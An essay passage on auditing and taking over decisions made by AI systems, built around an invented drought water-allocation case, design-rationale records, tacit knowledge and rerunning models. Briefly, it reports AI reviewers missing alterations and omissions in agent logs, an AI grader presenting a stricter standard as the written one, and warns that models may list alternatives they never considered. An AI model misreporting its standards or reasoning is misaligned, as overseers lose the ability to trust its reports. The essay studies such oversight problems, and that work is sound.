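AI could do much of the reading. Caputo imagines systems that examine every decision instead of a sample, look for inconsistencies and pass the difficult cases to people. He argues that for most decisions, the realistic alternative is no review at all. An AI system could detect that refusals of self-employed applicants had doubled in the third year. It could also compare thousands of records to find boilerplate, which a reviewer can't identify from a single record.

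Such a reader still needs something to compare the records with. *Hearsay* (2026) tested AI examiners and a panel of people on records of what AI agents had done. In all 16 frameworks audited, the software running the agent was the only writer of the record. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs. But the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations, and the two that were best at naming faults could not tell what the software had left out. Comparing the record with a separate ledger revealed both omissions and additions.

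Requiring longer records may not improve decisions. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two fairly small models reviewed proposed answers to 288 planning problems. When each model also had to write down one more figure about the option it recommended, the number of best possible answers fell from 23 to 17 for one model and rose from 24 to 34 for the other, though the second model also broke the problems' rules more often. The strongest current models might do much better, but an agency should test that before relying on them.

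An AI reader also needs a clear standard for what counts as an adequate reason. Brandes used a language model to grade the 25 platform statements, and the model reported a stricter standard than the written one as if it were the written one. A second AI system reviewed the grading, which led to a correction. Seven statements fully explained how the rule applied to the item under the written standard, but only one did under the stricter standard. If two AI readers applied such different standards to the county's refusals, the results would depend more on the readers than on the refusals.

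The AI reader should preferably be a different model from the one that made the decision. A model that treats irregular income as a sign of fraud will probably find that reason persuasive in a record. Even different models may share a mistake if they learned from similar text, and *TRACE* warns that fluent agreement among AI systems is neither truth nor authority. The county could test its AI reader by planting faults in records, as it would to test its officials.

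People would still have to deal with what the reader found. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million records that contained no mistakes, officials would have 10,000 false alarms to examine. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about a year, in addition to the time needed to correct real mistakes.

An AI reader might be most useful to a successor for searching the records. The four officials could ask it for the first refusals that cited irregular income and every change to the system in the month before. Its summary would be a new account written years after the events, so they would need to read the original records it cited before relying on it.

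## What a human successor needs that a court does not

Statements of reasons developed mainly to satisfy courts, so officials who take over from an AI system may not find what they need even if they can search every record. A judge can send a badly explained decision back to whoever made it. These officials have nobody to send it back to, and they also have to make the next decision.

The county's officials could correct a wrongly refused grant by paying it later. Mistakes in allocating water are harder to correct, because nobody can return last summer's supply and giving one district more leaves another with less.

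### An invented drought

In this invented example, a river authority uses an AI system to share out water during a drought. A published formula divides the water among several farming districts and a town, and the authority's rules allow departures from it for good reason. In each of three equally dry years, the formula would give the eastern district 50 million cubic metres, but the system gives it 41 million, or 18% less. The western district gets 6 million of the difference and the town gets 3 million. After the third year, the authority switches the system off and gives the job to its own staff.

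If the staff have only logs, they will find the river readings, the allocations and the software versions. They can work out who gained and who lost, but not whether there was a good reason. Incomplete records can also mislead people about where a problem lies, as Cobbe and colleagues warn. Perhaps the authority updated the software a week before the first allocation, so the staff blame the update, but the real cause was a new groundwater survey that arrived the same week and that nobody logged.

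If the authority wrote its reasons for a court, it would explain that the eastern district has wells while the western district and the town have none, that a survey found enough groundwater to make up the difference, and that the rules let it consider other sources of water. It would also answer the eastern district's objection that pumping is expensive. A judge could well uphold the cut on that basis.

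A fuller record would add four things:

- **Rejected options.** The system considered taking 3% from each of the remaining districts, which share 300 million cubic metres, but two of them had no wells and would have lost orchards. It also considered paying eastern farmers to leave fields unplanted, but the authority had no money for this.
- **Assumptions.** The eastern wells can supply 9 million cubic metres a year without lasting damage.
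- **Conditions for reconsidering.** Staff should reopen the decision if the water table falls more than two metres, or if money for payments becomes available.
- **Who has relied on the decision.** Eastern farmers borrowed $4 million to buy pumps. Western farmers planted 600 hectares of almond trees, which need the extra 6 million cubic metres every year.

American courts require some of this too, since an agency must discuss an obvious alternative. But an agency that expects a lawsuit has little reason to mention an option nobody else raised, or to say what would change its mind, because either could help its opponents. The farmers bought the pumps and planted the almond trees after the authority wrote its original statement, so it would have to keep adding to the file to include them.

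### Reviewing, continuing and reversing the allocation

Staff reviewing the cut can use the statement of reasons to look up the survey and check that the rules allow the authority to consider wells. With the fuller record, they can also ask whether the system overlooked a better option. They should not simply trust the system's list of rejected options, because a language model can easily list alternatives it never considered. But if the system tested its options in a separate river simulator, staff can check the simulator's log to see whether it ever ran the 3% cut.

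Continuing the policy is harder. In the fourth year the river is lower still, and the formula gives the eastern district only 30 million cubic metres. A new survey finds that its wells can now safely supply only 4 million. Three different rules would explain the old allocations, and they give different answers for this year:

| Possible rule for the eastern district | Allocation in the fourth year | Records that fit the rule |
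|---|---|---|
| 82% of the formula amount | 24.6 million | Logs |
| The formula amount minus the 9 million that the west and the town need | 21 million | Logs, statement of reasons |
| The formula amount minus what its wells can safely supply | 26 million | Logs, statement of reasons, fuller record |

The statement of reasons rules out a flat percentage cut, because it explains that the cut depended on groundwater. But it leaves unclear whether 9 million was the most the wells could supply or only the amount that other people needed. The fuller record resolves this by including the assumption about the wells. The difference between 21 and 26 million would water 500 hectares of almonds. The logs would have been more informative if they had covered more varied years, but a successor has no control over that.

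Suppose the staff would rather reverse the policy and return to the formula. With only the logs, they might not learn about the almond trees until the trees started to die. From the statement of reasons, they could tell whether the original ground still holds, but they would learn little about what has happened since. With the fuller record, they could give the western farmers notice, deal with the eastern farmers' debts, and ask whether the authority can now afford to pay people to leave fields unplanted, which was impossible three years ago but may now be the best option.

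Entries about reliance need checking, because western farmers have an incentive to say that they planted trees only because of the extra water. Planting dates would help test that claim. A long list of people who depend on a policy can also make a bad policy look permanent, although the law requires officials only to weigh those people's interests.

### What engineers write for each other

Software engineers have long had to change programs whose authors have left. In 1986, Parnas and Clements conceded in *A Rational Design Process* that nobody designs software in a perfectly rational way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers discover important facts halfway through or reuse an idea they happen to like. Parnas and Clements still advised engineers to write the documents an orderly process would have produced, which they called "faking" it. Mathematicians do something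 similar when they publish a polished proof very different from the first one they found.

Under *Chenery*, a court would reject an explanation constructed after the decision as a post hoc rationalisation. But an engineer changing a program mainly wants to know how it works, and an orderly explanation helps even if nobody reasoned in that order. The authority's staff need a similar explanation to continue the policy, but to review what the system did in the first year, they need the reasons it acted on at the time.

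These two needs can conflict. Parnas and Clements want engineers to rewrite the documents after every change as if the new design had been the original one. This keeps a manual consistent, but here it would erase the old assumption about the wells and the date it changed. The authority would do better to keep an up-to-date manual alongside dated records that nobody alters.

Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal in one respect. They record every alternative they considered and why they rejected it, because they expect a maintainer to ask about the same alternatives years later. They also warn against leaving the documents until the end of a project. By then the writers find the main choices too obvious to explain, so they record only minor points they might forget. An AI's operators could easily do the same, keeping careful notes on its settings but recording nothing about why the authority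 departed from its formula.

As evidence, they cite a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, an American military aircraft. Testers and programmers were still using it many years after the software entered service. Parnas helped write it, and one success does not show how often such documents are worth the effort.

Software teams use a shorter format, the architecture decision record, to document a single important choice. Brandes describes each record as containing the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. A team that changes its mind keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so the history isn't lost as it is in Parnas and Clements's method. These records have no place for the legal authority behind a decision, its limits or how to challenge it. An authority that takes water from farmers needs to record these things, even though a team revising its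 own design can manage without them.

Small experiments give recorded rationale some support. In 1996 Laurent Karsenty had six professional designers work with the documents from somebody else's design. About half of their questions were about the reasons behind it, and the recorded rationale answered roughly two in five of those. Lars Bratthall and colleagues (2000) asked 17 people to predict which parts of two software systems a change would affect, and found that a written rationale helped more clearly with one system than with the other. These studies suggest that newcomers want reasons and that writers are poor at guessing which reasons they will want. The authority could have a newcomer try to set an allocation from the record while the system is still running, then fill any gaps the newcomer finds.

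### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A more serious objection is that some of what a successor needs cannot be written down. The computer scientist Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' most important product is a "theory" in their heads. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of a program is as it is and respond sensibly to requests to change it.

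Naur describes programmers who set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had the annotated code, written discussions of the design and the original programmers' advice. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

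He attributes this to the need to see which existing feature a new demand resembles. In his view, a list of criteria can no more capture that resemblance than it can capture the likeness between two faces. The authority's staff could meet the same difficulty if the eastern district built a plant to recycle waste water. Under the record, they should allow for groundwater, so somebody would have to judge whether recycled water is a similar case. Both are alternative sources, but farmers paid for the plant and might never have built it if they had expected to lose river water as a result.

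Naur concludes that restoring a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He thinks a new team should usually discard the old program and solve the problem from scratch.

Laboratories have had similar trouble. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how scientists tried to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and those who succeeded had been in personal contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

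*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, and its design turned out significantly different.

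Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a huge task, so missing skills explain only part of the Soviet delay. Both countries eventually built a bomb, and the written description may still have helped them even though it did not remove the need to learn by doing.

### The lost impurity

Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a more recent case. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains these weapons, needed to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s. Nearly all the expert staff had left, and the only original facility that remained was a small pilot plant. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a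 year late, and the trouble cost $69 million.

According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed an impurity in the original to work as intended, so the agency had to change the process to restore it.

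If the original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, they could not have given it as a reason, but they could still have recorded exactly which raw materials they used. The river authority might have a similar problem. Suppose an old gauge reads 5% too low, so the system always leaves a little water in the reservoir by accident. New staff who replace the gauge and follow the written policy perfectly could run out of water in August.

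Sources disagree about how much Fogbank proves about lost knowledge. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. It blamed the need to build a new plant, though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder. The Center thinks poor planning did at least as much harm as a shortage of trained people. GAO partly supports this view, since the new plant opened about a year late and NNSA had made too little use of the pilot plant. Better records would probably have saved some time, but not the whole year.

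### How much a successor has to know

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The word "perhaps" matters because a better record solves the problem if people simply never wrote something down. Many of the reasons missing from the authority's logs are of this kind, including the groundwater survey and the limit on pumping.

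Naur's evidence for the stronger claim is thinner, since it comes from his own experience and what colleagues told him. The group with the compiler did produce a working program, and their documents covered the features they overlooked, so the problem may have been partly how those documents were organised. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, also disputes that a theory exists only in programmers' heads, arguing that it is spread across people, organisations, documents and running systems.

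Naur's advice to start afresh also leaves a use for records. A new team that designed its own water policy would still need to know how much the wells can supply, who has planted trees and which farmers are in debt. It could use these facts without adopting the old system's way of thinking. American law, under *Fox*, also allows this approach.

Unlike a retired engineer, an AI system can also be stored as an exact copy. Whatever it learned about sharing water is in the model, its instructions and any notes it kept. Storing these preserves the ability to set allocations but does not give that ability to the staff. They could learn some of it by working with the system for a season, drafting their own allocations before seeing the system's and asking it about each difference. Its explanations might be false, so the staff should trust them only as far as they help predict its next allocation,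 which is similar to how Mayne and colleagues tested explanations.

The weapons laboratories now rely on both methods. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the laboratory's research archive and new ways of teaching weapons staff.

### Running an old decision again

Staff can also learn from the old system by giving it a past case again. To repeat the first year's allocation as closely as possible, they would need:

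- the exact version of the model
- the full prompt, including standing instructions and any notes the system had kept from earlier cases
- the inputs as they stood that day, without later corrections
- the same versions of its tools, such as the river simulator and any databases it searched
- its settings, including how much randomness they allowed and how long it could reason.

If the survey office has since corrected its groundwater figures, a run with the corrected file tests a decision that nobody made.

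Even with all of this in place, the answer may differ. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and most systems then choose among the likely ones at random. An operator can turn this off by always taking the likeliest fragment, but small differences can remain because computers round numbers as they add them. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits:

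(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A busy server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two fragments of text are almost equally likely to come next, these differences can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were the same.

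The authority should therefore rerun a decision many times. If 46 runs out of 50 give the eastern district between 40 and 42 million cubic metres, the original allocation was typical of the system. If only three do, it was probably a fluke, and the staff have less reason to treat it as a policy. Either way, the original decision determined what the farmers received, and the new runs are only evidence about it.

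Some decisions cannot be repeated, perhaps because a human made part of the judgment. Whoever writes the record should note this because, as Brandes points out, a reader who knows about the judgment is better off than one who assumes the decision was calculated.

Once a supplier withdraws a model, its customers usually cannot run any of these tests. An authority that uses an open-weight model can keep the files, but it will also need suitable hardware and the old software. Some suppliers keep their retired models. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not guarantee that customers can run them. Testing a replacement model shows only how that model would decide the case. If it would allocate 46 million cubic metres, that result does not explain why the old model allocated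 41 million.

The authority should therefore test the old model thoroughly before retiring it. Staff could lower the formula amount from 50 million to 40 and then 30, changing nothing else. Allocations of about 41, 31 and 21 million would show that the system subtracts a fixed volume, not a percentage. Staff could then return the formula amount to 50 million, reduce the safe supply from the wells to 4 million, and see whether the allocation rises to 46 million. Later staff could learn from a few hundred such results how the system behaved in situations that never arose while it was in use, though not in situations that nobody thought to test.

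### Understanding a decision without being able to undo it

By the end of the third year, the eastern district has missed out on 27 million cubic metres of river water. A court can declare an allocation void from the beginning, but neither that ruling nor a perfect record would refill the wells or bring back the failed crops and the farmers who sold their land. If heavy pumping has compacted the ground, the aquifer may never again hold as much water.

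Staff may also lack the means to carry out a better policy. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as that network breaks up. He wants this to happen to nuclear weapons, but a river authority could lose its own skills and institutions in the same way by accident. If the AI system also controlled the canal gates, the authority may have dismissed their operators, and nobody may have measured a well by hand for three years.

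Keeping such skills is expensive. GAO reports that $24 million of the $69 million that Fogbank's problems cost went on keeping a warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. Somebody also needs to watch for any condition for reconsidering a decision. The record may include an instruction to reopen the allocation if the water table falls by two metres, but the instruction is useless if the authority stopped measuring the water table when it switched the system off.

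The authority could have made a reversal much easier at the start. It could have told the western farmers in writing that the extra water was temporary, so that more of them would plant wheat instead of almonds, since they can stop growing wheat after one season. It could also have kept a few gate operators and had them run the canals for a week every month.
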